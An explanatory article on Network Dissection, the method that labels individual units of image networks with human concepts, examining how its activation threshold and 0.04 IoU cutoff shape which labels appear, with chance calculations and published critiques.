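# Single-unit concept alignment: a real feature of the network or a product of the scoring threshold

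## How a unit gets a concept label, and what the label is taken to show

Single-unit concept labelling is a technique from interpretability research, the field that tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers take one unit, a small part of the network, find the inputs that make it most active, and name it after what people recognise in those inputs, such as "airplane", "grass" or "wheel". *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard automatic procedure for image networks, which is named after the paper. Its labels have encouraged the belief that networks store human concepts one per unit. Critics argue that the labels depend heavily on the procedure's numerical cutoffs and word list, and that a match between a unit and a word proves less than it seems to.

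### Units, concepts and two ways of storing them

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many simple elements that take a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and output a number. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images in this literature, each element is a small filter that slides over the whole image. It produces a grid of numbers called an activation map, with one number, or activation, per position. Activations are high where the filter's pattern appears. A unit here means one such filter channel, or one neuron in other kinds of layer. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), use the word more broadly for any scalar function of the network's input, including weighted sums of neurons. A concept is a property that people have a name for and can point to in examples.

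The units in a network need not correspond one-to-one with concepts. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, described two basic options. In a local representation, the network uses one unit for each thing it represents. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many things. They agreed that the local scheme is easier to understand, but thought the distributed one makes better use of a network's abilities, partly because it generalises without extra machinery. For example, suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the connections of its chimpanzee pattern. If its gorilla pattern is similar, the same adjustment strengthens its prediction that gorillas like onions.

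Neuroscientists half-jokingly use the term "grandmother neuron" for the extreme local case, a cell that responds only when a person sees or thinks of her grandmother. Its opposite is the polysemantic unit, which responds to several features. According to *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), the emerging view among interpretability researchers is that populations of polysemantic units are in superposition, which means that together they represent more features than the layer has dimensions.

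Bau and colleagues framed their question in terms of disentangled representations. A photograph depends on factors such as the lighting and the pose and location of the objects. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that a disentangled representation holds each of these factors separately, in just a few of its dimensions. Such a representation can also be distributed. In *Representation Learning* (2012), Bengio, Courville and Vincent wanted both properties, with many units jointly describing an image but the factors kept apart. Bau and colleagues chose a stricter measure, the match between one unit and one concept. They expected inner layers to be partly nonlocal, and they knew that a concept often aligns with a combination of units. They wanted to measure how close a layer comes to the fully interpretable extreme of one variable per concept.

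### Network Dissection step by step

The procedure starts with labelled images. Bau and colleagues merged several existing datasets into Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which covers 1,197 concepts in six categories.

| Category | Classes | Average number of images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
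| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The six counts add up to 1,376, more than the stated total, presumably because some words name a class in more than one category. Scene and texture labels cover whole images. Most other labels mark the thing pixel by pixel, and every pixel also has one of eleven colour names. The group merged the sources so that each class corresponded to an English word, dropped distinctions such as "left" and "top", and kept only labels with at least ten images. A pixel can belong to several concepts at once, so a black pixel from the source class "left front cat leg" counts as cat, leg and black.

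The network needs no further training. Bau and colleagues run every Broden image $x$ through it and record the activation map $A_k(x)$ of each unit $k$. They then pool all the activations of that unit, over every position in every image, and find the value $T_k$ that only 0.5% of them exceed:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

$T_k$ differs from unit to unit because some units have larger activations than others, but the share of activations above it is the same for every unit.

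An activation map is coarser than the image it came from, so bilinear interpolation enlarges it to the resolution of the annotations, filling in the new positions with weighted averages of their neighbours. The enlarged map, $S_k(x)$, then becomes a binary mask, $M_k(x)$, which contains every pixel where $S_k(x)$ is at least $T_k$. The mask records only whether a pixel reaches the threshold, so one just over it counts as much as the unit's highest peak, while one just under it is excluded.

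The last step is to compare the mask with $L_c(x)$, the region that the annotations assign to concept $c$. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the mask and the concept region overlap, divided by the total area they cover together.

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The vertical bars denote pixel counts. The sums run only over images with at least one label from the same category as $c$, because the source collections do not all have the same kinds of labels. Without this restriction, an airplane in a texture photograph that has no object labels would count as background.

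Suppose annotators have marked an airplane in an image of ten by ten pixels, and the marked region is four rows high and five columns wide, or 20 pixels. A unit's enlarged map reaches $T_k$ in a block two rows high and five columns wide, or 10 pixels, and the two blocks share two rows and three columns. The intersection is then 6 pixels, the union is 20 + 10 − 6 = 24, and the IoU on this one image is 6/24 = 0.25. The unit's mask can fill 10% of this image because the 0.5% figure holds over the whole dataset, and a unit may reach $T_k$ at few or no pixels in most images and at many pixels in a few.

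The published score, however, sums the intersections and unions over all the images before dividing. In a second image, the unit might never reach $T_k$ and so miss a 30-pixel airplane. In a third, which has other labelled objects but no airplane, it might mark 12 pixels. The intersections would still sum to 6, but the unions would sum to 24 + 30 + 12 = 66 and the IoU would drop to 0.09, so missed airplanes and false alarms both lower the score. A fourth image with no object labels would not count toward either sum, however strongly the unit responded to it.

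Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04, so the toy unit qualifies. A real unit may qualify for several concepts, but it keeps only the top-ranked label. To grade a whole layer, they count the distinct concepts among its labels and call this the number of unique detectors, so ten airplane units add only one to the count. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision* (2025) applies the same 0.04 threshold to learned directions instead of single units, and reports 407 detectors in one ResNet18 network but only 269 different concepts.

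The procedure therefore has two thresholds. The activation threshold $T_k$ determines which pixels enter a unit's mask, so changing it changes the IoU and possibly the top-scoring concept. The IoU cutoff of 0.04 applies to the finished scores. Changing it alters how many units count as detectors, but not the scores or the ranking of concepts for each unit.

Later versions vary the settings. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, raised the share of activations above the threshold to 1%, replaced the human annotations with a computer vision model that marks 1,825 concepts, and kept the IoU cutoff at 4%. Their main example is unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a network they had trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The unit received the label "airplane" with an IoU of 9.0%. The training data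 had no airplane labels, only scene labels such as airfield, hangar and runway, and pictures of those scenes do not always contain an airplane.

### Do people agree with the labels?

A score computed from pixels might produce names that strike people as wrong, so the 2017 paper includes a human check. The check used a version of AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5), trained on scene photographs. In an earlier study by Zhou and others, raters had written a short phrase for each of its units after looking at the image patches that activated the unit most. Other raters then judged whether the phrase was valid, and only units whose phrase passed went into the comparison. For these units, paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at fifteen images with the most active regions highlighted and voted yes or no on whether a given phrase described most of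 them. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same work, adds that the human phrases and the automatic labels came in random order and that the raters did not know which was which.

| Layer | Units in the comparison | Human-written labels accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
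| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels at conv5, compared with 91% of the human-written ones. At conv1, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human-written ones. Bau and colleagues attributed the poor conv1 result to Broden, whose colours and textures described only a minority of these low-level units well.

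The 71% figure for conv5 is respectable, but it covers only 194 of the layer's 256 units, because the comparison left out the 62 for which people had found no valid description. It amounts to about 138 units, a little over half the layer. Results also differ by type of concept. In Zhou and colleagues' breakdown of the conv5 figures, raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels on object units but only 39% on texture units, where they accepted 96% of the human phrases. Some of the disagreements are mild. For one conv4 unit, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the procedure returned "crosswalk". For another, people wrote "windows" and the procedure returned "chequered".

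A more basic limit is that the raters saw only the regions where a unit is most active, which is also the part of its activity that the score uses. Their agreement supports the label as a name for what those regions have in common, but does not show how the unit behaves over the other 99.5% of its activations.

### Four claims in one label

Suppose a unit has passed the cutoff and the raters accept the label "airplane". People may draw at least four conclusions from this, and each needs separate evidence.

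The most modest claim is that the unit's strong activations coincide with airplanes to some measurable degree. An IoU bears directly on this claim, which is also close to the weakest sense of representation. *Use and usability* (2026) describes a lowest level of representation at which an internal state need only carry information about something, whether or not that information affects behaviour, so that a person's heart rate represents how excited or anxious the person is. By that standard a detector represents its concept, but so may many units that have an IoU below 0.04.

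Exclusiveness is the grandmother-neuron claim that the unit responds to airplanes and little else. A unit can have a fair IoU with a concept and still be far from exclusive. Bau and colleagues themselves show a unit in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, that activates on both jets and white ellipsoids. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) uses statistics designed to test for selectivity in TabPFN, a model for tabular data. It finds some neurons with statistically significant but moderate selectivity for a single high-level concept, which falls short of exclusiveness.

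The claim of a special basis concerns the layer as a whole. The activity of 256 units can be represented as a point in a space with 256 axes, one per unit, and these axes are the layer's natural basis. Any other direction in the space is a weighted mixture of units, which researchers can score against Broden in the same way. If arbitrary directions received labels as readily as single units do, researchers would have no particular reason to study single units. Bau and colleagues took it as their default assumption that arbitrary directions do receive labels as readily. Their alternative hypothesis was that training converges on axes that line up with meaningful factors. They tested the two by rotating the axes and counting unique detectors again.

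Finally, the IoU does not measure whether the network uses the unit, although an airplane label can suggest that the network recognises airfields partly by means of it. The formula has no term for the network's output, so a unit that tracked airplanes perfectly would get the same score even if no later layer used its activations.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) builds two of these claims into its definition of when a part of a model represents a learned concept. The first condition, coactivation, is that the part becomes active when the model receives instances of the concept. The second, functional role, is that removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes what the concept does in the prediction. For instance, a network represents addition in some part if that part is active whenever the network adds, and if the network can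 no longer solve common addition problems once the part is removed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria that Harding proposed for natural language processing in 2023. Two of them resemble Freiesleben's conditions, requiring that the activations bear information about a property and that the system use that information to perform its task. The third concerns misrepresentation.

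Freiesleben's conditions correspond to association and use. They do not address exclusiveness, and they do not require the part to be a single unit, since he allows compositions of parts. His definition is harder to satisfy than a high IoU in one respect, because it also requires use. It is easier in another, because a pattern spread over forty units could meet both conditions even if none of those units earned a label on its own.

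Researchers disagree about what the labels establish. Freiesleben names Olah and colleagues, writing in 2020, as perhaps the strongest proponents of the view that single units store individual concepts, and he puts Bau and colleagues in the same camp. The Bau group's wording has changed with its evidence. In 2017 it called its results consistent with a "partially disentangled representation", and on the *Network Dissection* project page, Bau, Zhou and colleagues call the interpretable units found so far "just a hint". The labels alone could not show how a network uses its units, but by 2020 the group had also run experiments that removed units, and it said that the object detection is not spurious and that each unit matters to a specific set of classes.

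Freiesleben also lists Räz (2023) as a proponent, but Räz's position in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* is more guarded than that suggests. He accepts that such methods give evidence that networks learn non-trivial relations between concepts, but argues that they are unreliable because they specify a concept through a set of instances, which leaves its meaning underdetermined.

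In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) use work on single neurons as one of two case studies of how reliance on intuition can produce illusory progress, and ask researchers to state hypotheses that an experiment could refute. Freiesleben thinks networks probably do learn some human concepts but doubts that they store them in single units. He finds the coactivation weak, the 0.04 cutoff surprisingly low, and the evidence on functional role unconvincing. He says he would change his mind if shown a network in which individual units coactivate with human concepts and removing those units destroys the concepts' role in prediction.

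## What the arithmetic of the overlap score allows

Whether 0.04 is a low bar depends on which scores are possible, and Network Dissection's settings determine much of that before anyone runs a network. Let $q$ be the share of pixels where a unit is active, $p$ the share that the concept covers, and $i$ the share where both are present. The union is then $p + q - i$, because adding the two regions counts the shared part twice:

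$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{i}{p + q - i}$$

For a given unit and concept, $p$ and $q$ are fixed, so the score depends only on the overlap $i$.

### The highest possible score and the chance score

The overlap can be no larger than the smaller of the two regions. In the best case the smaller region lies wholly inside the larger one, and the union is just the larger region:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\max} = \frac{\min(p, q)}{\max(p, q)}$$

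Only a concept of the same size as the unit's mask can reach a score of 1. Network Dissection sets $q$ at 0.005, so the mask covers 0.5% of the pixels. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, a unit can score at most 0.1, even when its whole mask lies on the concept. If the concept covers more than 12.5%, the maximum score falls below the 0.04 threshold and no unit can qualify. A concept that covers less than 0.02% of the pixels can't qualify either, because it fills less than 4% of the mask even if the unit marks all of it.

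Now suppose that the unit and the concept have nothing to do with each other. A share $p$ of the unit's active pixels will still land on the concept by coincidence, which makes the overlap $pq$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{chance}} = \frac{pq}{p + q - pq}$$

Ecologists use the same ratio, under the name Jaccard or Tanimoto coefficient, to measure how often two species occupy the same sites. *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* (Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues, 2019) proved that this formula gives the ratio's expected value when the two species occur independently. The chance score is always below the smaller of $p$ and $q$, so with $q$ at 0.005 it stays under 0.005 for every concept. The cutoff of 0.04 is more than eight times the chance score.

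Solving the IoU formula for $i$ shows what a unit must do to reach exactly 0.04.

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Chance IoU | Active pixels inside the concept at IoU 0.04 | Part of the concept marked at IoU 0.04 | Overlap relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.10 | 0.0005 | 4.2% | 42% | 85 times |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.0025 | 7.7% | 7.7% | 15 times |
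| 5% | 0.10 | 0.0046 | 42% | 4.2% | 8.5 times |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.0048 | 81% | 4.0% | 8.1 times |

When a unit just qualifies as a detector for a concept covering 0.5% of the pixels, 92% of the unit's active pixels are outside the concept. For a concept covering 10% of the pixels, only 19% are outside, yet both units have the same score and count equally as detectors.

Mainali, Slud and colleagues (2022) made this objection to the Jaccard coefficient in biology, in *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity*. The coefficient's range and chance level both shift with how common the two species are, so the same value can indicate strong attraction in one pair and strong avoidance in another. Their reanalysis of plant records from the Tuscan islands, using an index based on odds ratios, reversed the published conclusion about which islands had the more stable plant communities.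 For a unit and a concept, the odds ratio divides the odds that the unit is active on the concept by the odds that it is active elsewhere. At an IoU of 0.04, it is about 152 for a concept covering 0.05% of the pixels, 18 at 0.5%, 15 at 5% and 39 at 10%.

These differences affect whole categories of Broden. Broden labels every pixel with one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers 9.1% of the pixels. To qualify for a colour of that size, a unit needs about 74% of its active pixels to fall on it. A unit cannot qualify for a colour that covers more than an eighth of the dataset.

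Scenes are much easier to match. If each scene image has one scene label, the average scene covers 1/468 of the relevant pixels, or 0.2%. A unit then qualifies with about 5.5% of its active pixels in photographs of that scene. Those pixels can be anywhere in the photographs, because a scene's mask covers the whole image. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) cites an argument by Harth that a high percentage of scene labels is undesirable in some circumstances, and describes a modified IoU that penalises sparse overlap to reduce that percentage. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), 165 of the 269 concepts found in ResNet18 were scenes and one was a colour. That fits the arithmetic, although Broden also has many more scene names than colour names.

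### The active share is not always 0.5%

The table assumes that $q$ is 0.005 in every comparison. That is a unit's active share over the whole dataset, but the share can differ within the images that count toward a given category's scores. Suppose images with material labels made up a tenth of the dataset and one unit were active almost only in them. Its active share within those images would be close to 5%. For a material that covered 20% of their pixels, the chance score would be 0.042, so the unit could pass the cutoff with no preference for that material over any other.

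This is an extreme case, and the problem hardly arises for colours, because every image has colour labels. But it means that the eightfold margin over chance depends on the standard value of $q$ and is not guaranteed for each label. In 2020, Bau and colleagues used a 1% active share with the same cutoff, which halves the margin to about fourfold.

### Which of Freiesleben's objections survive

Freiesleben correctly notes that the cutoff comes "without further explication". Zhou and colleagues give no derivation in their longer account either, saying only that the relative ordering of networks remains stable under other cutoffs. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021), which applies Network Dissection to chest X-rays, argues similarly that because the threshold affects the count, the interesting result is the difference between models, such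 as a trained one and its untrained starting point. This is a reasonable defence of comparisons between networks, but it does not help anyone decide whether a particular unit with an IoU of 0.05 deserves its label.

His complaint that 0.04 is far too low is weaker. He describes a unit at the cutoff as "highlighting the same regions in 4% of cases", but IoU is not a percentage of agreement. Two regions of equal size that share half their area have an IoU of 0.33. At 0.04, between 4% and 100% of the active pixels can lie on the concept, depending on the concept's size. Most concepts cannot reach an IoU of 1, and 0.04 is high compared with chance. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* also found that IoU nearly always fell, as it should, when true labels were removed from a concept or false ones were added.

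His remark that even the best example units match their concepts only to 30% rests on the same misreading. The number is accurate, since the selected units on the project page of Bau and colleagues score from 0.058 to 0.293. If the concept behind the top score covers 0.5% of the pixels, about 45% of the unit's active pixels lie on it. If it covers 1.7%, nearly all of them do, but the unit still misses about 70% of the concept's area. A weaker form of his objection still holds, because none of these units marks out its concept completely. Some of that shortfall comes from the 0.5% setting and from activation maps too coarse to follow an outline.

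Freiesleben also points out that only a small fraction of ResNet's units exceed the cutoff and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. The small fraction of units is fair evidence against the view that units in general store human concepts. The fraction of concepts is harder to interpret, because some concepts cannot reach the cutoff. An object that appears in ten photographs out of 20,000 and fills 5% of each covers 0.0025% of the pixels. Its overlap score cannot exceed 0.005, so Network Dissection would not count a unit for it even if the unit detected the object perfectly.

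Finally, he says that 37 ResNet units can be linked to "airplane". This counts against the idea that the network keeps its concept of an airplane in a single place, and the arithmetic does not remove that difficulty, though the evidence for each individual unit is no weaker. A concept that covers much more than 0.5% of the pixels would need several units to mark all of it in any case.

### Choosing the best of 1,197 concepts

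The chance formula applies to a concept chosen in advance, but Network Dissection tries all 1,197 concepts and keeps the one with the highest score. The highest of many chance scores is well above the average. If each concept independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the threshold by luck, about 70% of meaningless units would get a label.

Chance can inflate the scores of rare concepts the most, because a few coincidental overlaps change those scores a great deal. The 468 scenes have an average of 38 images each, or about 17,800 in total. A unit that is active over the whole of 89 randomly chosen images (0.5% of the total) and inactive everywhere else has an expected IoU of 0.0015 with a scene of average size. But among 468 scenes, at least one will almost certainly contain two of the 89 images, which gives an IoU of 0.016, more than ten times the expected score. About a third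 of the time, some scene will contain three and score 0.024. For a concept that fills 1,000 images, the expected score is 0.0046, and the highest score among 468 such concepts would typically be only about 0.012.

However, a scene in this example would need five of the 89 images to pass the cutoff, which would happen for fewer than one unit in a thousand. This suggests that a cutoff of 0.04 guards well against pure coincidence, at least when $q$ is close to 0.005. The calculation assumes that scenes are equal in size and that a unit's activity is unrelated to anything in the photographs, but neither assumption is realistic.

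Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the choice of label as a statistical problem in its own right. They ask how far the measured score of the winning concept might be from its true score on the wider population of images. For IoU, their margin of error at confidence $1 - \delta$ is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

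where $n$ is the number of examples in the union. To make the margin hold for every concept at once, they replace $\delta$ with $\delta$ divided by the number of concepts. At 95% confidence, a margin of 0.04 requires about 1,150 examples for one concept and about 3,370 for 1,197 of them. An average scene and the unit in the example above have a union of only about 127 images. The formula covers the worst case, though, and errors are usually much smaller when the true score is near zero.

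In their simulation of a rare concept, present in one input out of a thousand, IoU had a much smaller error than recall, the share of the concept's examples on which the unit is active. But the true IoU was only 0.018, although recall was 90%. The unit was active on 5% of all inputs, so its IoU could not have exceeded 0.02.

Yan and colleagues also tested how stable the winning labels are. They resampled the probing dataset 100 times with replacement, ran the labelling on each sample, and collected the labels that accounted for at least 95 of the 100 runs. On the ResNet-50 neurons they examined, Network Dissection's labels were more stable than those of CLIP-Dissect, a method that uses a model trained on images and text. So the winning label does not usually depend on a few particular images. But resampling cannot show that the label is correct, because a systematic confusion between two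 concepts recurs in every sample. Their theoretical guarantee likewise assumes that the correct concept clearly outscores all the others.

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the highest-scoring label is correct, using the output units of trained networks, whose meanings are known. Network Dissection found the correct label for about 95% of the outputs of two segmentation networks, which assign a class to each pixel, but for only 19% to 20% of the outputs of three ImageNet classifiers. The classifier test was unfavourable to Network Dissection because those outputs have no activation map and the masks came from bounding boxes. The threshold may also have lowered the score. With 20,000 images and 1,000 classes, each class has about 20 images, but a 0.5% threshold makes each unit active on 100. Even a perfect unit is therefore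 active on about 80 images of other classes, and a similar class whose objects fill larger boxes can score higher than the correct one.

### Measuring chance with shuffled labels

A permutation test would measure the effect of selection directly. Researchers would keep a unit's masks fixed, move each image's complete set of annotations to another image in the same category, and rerun the search for the best concept. A thousand such shuffles would give a thousand best scores for a unit with no real relation to the content of the images. A real score above 95% of these would be significant for that unit. In a layer of 256 units, about 13 would pass by chance, so researchers would also need to correct for the number of units.

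Shuffling whole annotations would preserve each concept's size, typical position and clumping of pixels, as well as the length of the list. Sky would still be at the top of most images, so a unit that was active near the top of any photograph would also score well on "sky" in the shuffled data, and the test would show that position could explain its original score. Chung and colleagues offer a resampling test for their coefficient on the same principle, but it treats positions as independent. Neighbouring pixels are correlated, so applying their test pixel by pixel would make weak matches look far too certain.

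No test of this kind appears to have been published for Network Dissection itself. Bykov and colleagues note that small positive IoUs might be random, and their own method replaces IoU with a score that has a standard significance test. But that test assumes the concept was chosen in advance, while the method searches for the best one among as many as 1,473 ImageNet classes and broader categories. For a meaningless unit, about 74 of those 1,473 would pass at the 5% level by chance.

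*In Search of Grandmother Cells* does correct for selection, though it uses a different score and medical records instead of images. Its significance test multiplies the smallest p-value by twice the number of neuron–concept pairs. After this correction, the best pair was significant in two of four prediction tasks. In the other two, the p-values were 0.89 and 1.00, even though one of those neurons had the strongest association with its concept of any of the network's 2,304 neurons.

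*Look, Listen and Learn* (2017) uses another control, an untrained network. Its trained vision and audio networks had units with a high preference for 10 and 11 of 34 action classes, respectively, while networks with random weights had such units for only one class each. With a looser threshold, the counts rose to 23 and 20 for the trained networks and to four and three for the random ones. These figures suggest that up to about a sixth of the matched classes could appear without training. But an untrained network is not quite a measure of chance, because even random filters respond to real differences in colour and contrast.

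## What happens to the labels when the thresholds are moved

At the standard IoU cutoff, Zhou and colleagues find the most unique detectors in ResNet, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They claim that this order would stay the same at other cutoffs, but they give no counts at those cutoffs to support the claim.

The claim would hold if one network's scores were consistently higher than another's, because that network would then have more units above any cutoff. It could fail if one network had many mediocre matches and another had a few excellent ones. The order also depends on what researchers count. VGG moves from third to first when researchers rank networks by unique detectors per unit in the layer. The claim covers only the IoU cutoff, not the activation threshold.

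### Moving the IoU cutoff

MIT CSAIL, where Bau and Zhou developed Network Dissection, publishes a full list of scores for conv3, the third convolutional layer of AlexNet. At the standard cutoff, 101 of the 384 units count as detectors, covering 38 concepts. The list rounds scores to two decimals, so a recount at other cutoffs is approximate.

| IoU cutoff, applied to rounded scores | Detectors | Distinct concepts | Texture units | Object units | Part, scene and colour units |
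|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 101 | 38 | 57 | 31 | 13 |
| 0.06 | 57 | 27 | 38 | 14 | 5 |
| 0.08 | 29 | 18 | 23 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 13 | 9 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

With exact scores, the number of detectors would be between 40 and 57 at a cutoff of 0.06, and between 18 and 29 at 0.08. Doubling the cutoff from 0.04 to 0.08 therefore removes at least 70% of the detectors. Raising the cutoff also changes what conv3 seems to do. At 0.04, almost a third of its detectors are for objects such as grass, trees and skyscrapers, but at 0.10 only texture detectors remain.

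Some of the textures' advantage may come from concept size. The average texture covers 1/47 of the texture images, or about 2%, so a unit with the standard active share can score up to 0.235 on it. The same unit cannot score above 0.05 on an object that covers 10% of the relevant pixels. Whatever the cause, a higher cutoff would favour networks with many texture detectors over networks with many object detectors. Zhou and colleagues found more texture detectors in self-supervised networks, which learn without human labels, and more object detectors in networks trained on labelled photographs.

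The scores have no natural gap at the 0.04 cutoff. Forty units have scores that round to 0.04, of which 17 pass and 23 fail. "Grass" is the best label for 18 units, with scores from 0.08 down to 0.01, but only nine of them pass the cutoff and count as grass detectors. Lowering the cutoff to 0.03 would add between 23 and 80 detectors to the layer.

The cutoff falls in the middle of the distribution in other networks too. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) reports that the best scores the standard method finds in the last layer of ResNet18 average 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 63% of units would pass at 0.04, 37% at 0.06 and 16% at 0.08. For AlexNet, the average is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.02. On the same assumption, ResNet18 would have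 a larger share of detectors than AlexNet at all three cutoffs, which gives Zhou and colleagues' claim some support for this pair.

### Moving the activation threshold

Doubling the active share to 1%, as Bau and colleagues did in 2020, changes the scores a unit can get even if the unit itself stays the same. The largest concept for which a unit can qualify grows from 12.5% of the pixels to 25%, and the smallest grows from 0.02% to 0.04%. The highest possible score rises from 0.10 to 0.20 for a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, but falls from 1 to 0.5 for one that covers 0.5%. Bau and colleagues also changed the images and the concept list, so their counts do not isolate the effect of the threshold.

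To isolate the effect of the threshold, La Rosa and colleagues labelled each of 100 random units several times, using the top 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of its activations. They did the same with the weakest non-zero activations. As the top range widened, more units received colour labels and fewer received object labels.

They rejected larger masks as an explanation for the shift, partly because colour and object segments have similar average areas. That argument is weak because the score sums over all the images, and the average colour occurs in far more of Broden's images than the average object. A colour can therefore cover much more of the dataset even if its segments are no larger. For a concept that covers 9.1% of the pixels, raising the active share from 0.5% to 20% increases the highest possible IoU from 0.055 to 0.455. For a concept that covers 0.5%, the same change reduces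 the maximum from 1 to 0.025.

Their other argument is better. Ranges of the same size at the top and bottom of a unit's activations produced different mixes of categories. Mask size cannot explain this difference because the masks were equal in size, so the level of activation itself must affect which concept scores highest.

### Labels for five ranges of activation

La Rosa and colleagues then replaced the single threshold with five ranges. They split all of a unit's non-zero activations over the dataset into these ranges with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby values. For each range, they marked the pixels whose activations fell inside it and searched for the label with the highest IoU. The concepts came from ADE20K, a collection of annotated scene photographs that is also part of Broden, and a label could be a logical formula of three concepts, such as "black OR blue OR grey".

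The table gives averages for ResNet18. A "default label" is one that the procedure also assigns in untrained networks.

| Activations used | IoU | Active pixels that lie on the label | Part of the label's area marked | Units with a default label | Predictions that change when the range is masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5%, one concept | 0.05 | 14% | 15% | – | – |
| Top 0.5%, three-concept formula | 0.08 | 15% | 18% | – | 12.9% |
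| Range 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 54% | 34% | 93% | 9.7% |
| Range 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 18% | 37% | 12.9% |
| Range 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 16% | 1% | 12.3% |
| Range 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 15% | 0% | 11.6% |
| Range 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 22% | 18% | 0% | 13.8% |

At the top of the scale, most of the improvement over Network Dissection comes from the longer labels. Allowing three concepts per label raises the IoU from 0.05 to 0.08, and widening the range adds only 0.01. La Rosa and colleagues warn that longer labels can raise IoU artificially.

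The weakest activations score highest by a wide margin. Their labels are often unions of colours, or of colours and very common things, such as "black OR blue OR sky", and the same few labels recur across many units. To test whether weak activations encode colour, La Rosa and colleagues ran the procedure on untrained networks, where every range received labels of this kind. They concluded that the search converges on these labels when activations are random, and called the ranges that receive them unspecialised.

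A random match can score 0.27 when the label and the active region are both large. Suppose that a label covers 54% of all pixels, that a range of activations covers 34%, and that the two are unrelated. Then 54% of the active pixels will lie on the label and 34% of the label's area will be active, which are the averages measured for the weakest range. The IoU will be 0.26, more than six times the detector cutoff. Other sizes could produce the same averages, so this doesn't prove that the match is accidental, but it shows that chance alone could explain it. A researcher who lowers the activation threshold therefore has to work out a new baseline.

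Another check by La Rosa and colleagues also fails to detect the default labels. They masked everything in an image outside the labelled region and measured how closely the unit's activations in a given range resembled the original ones. The similarity averaged 0.64 for the weakest range and 0.58 for the strongest. A label whose region fills half the image leaves half the image visible, so a high similarity is unsurprising.

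The default labels belong to activations near zero, which are not always the lowest ones. ResNet18 applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so its smallest non-zero activations are close to zero. The tested layer of DenseNet161 has no ReLU, so its activations can be negative. In that layer, 95% of units had default labels in the middle range, which contains the values around zero, compared with 5% in the lowest range and 5% in the highest.

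In ResNet18, the three upper activation ranges almost never have default labels. This is better evidence of learned associations than their IoU scores are, and it covers activations well below the top 0.5%. La Rosa and colleagues describe "progressive specialization", in which weaker activations match general concepts such as building or sky and stronger ones match more specific objects. Unit 455, for example, responds to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises.

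Some of this pattern may come from how the procedure enlarges activation maps. Interpolation fills the space between a peak and its surroundings with intermediate values, so a unit that responds only to airplanes will have a ring of moderate activation around each airplane. In many photographs that ring lies on the sky. La Rosa and colleagues observe that weaker activations tend to surround the objects the stronger ones mark, but they treat this as part of how units specialise. Comparing the labels with those from the original coarse maps would help separate the two explanations.

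La Rosa and colleagues preferred k-means to fixed percentages for setting the boundaries between ranges, because a fixed boundary can split the activations for one concept between two ranges. With more than five ranges, many labels repeated and fewer than about 30% were new. They also say that the labels depend heavily on the ranges the clustering finds.

### How many units respond to unrelated concepts?

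Mu and Andreas, who introduced formula labels in 2020, looked at units' strongest activations and judged 31% of units to be polysemantic. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 random ResNet18 units by hand and counted a unit as polysemantic unless its labels were related across all five activation ranges. The share rose to about 85%. Unit 368, for example, matches windmills, closets and amusement parks at different levels of activation. The remaining 15% or so had related labels at every level, and La Rosa and colleagues call them highly specialised.

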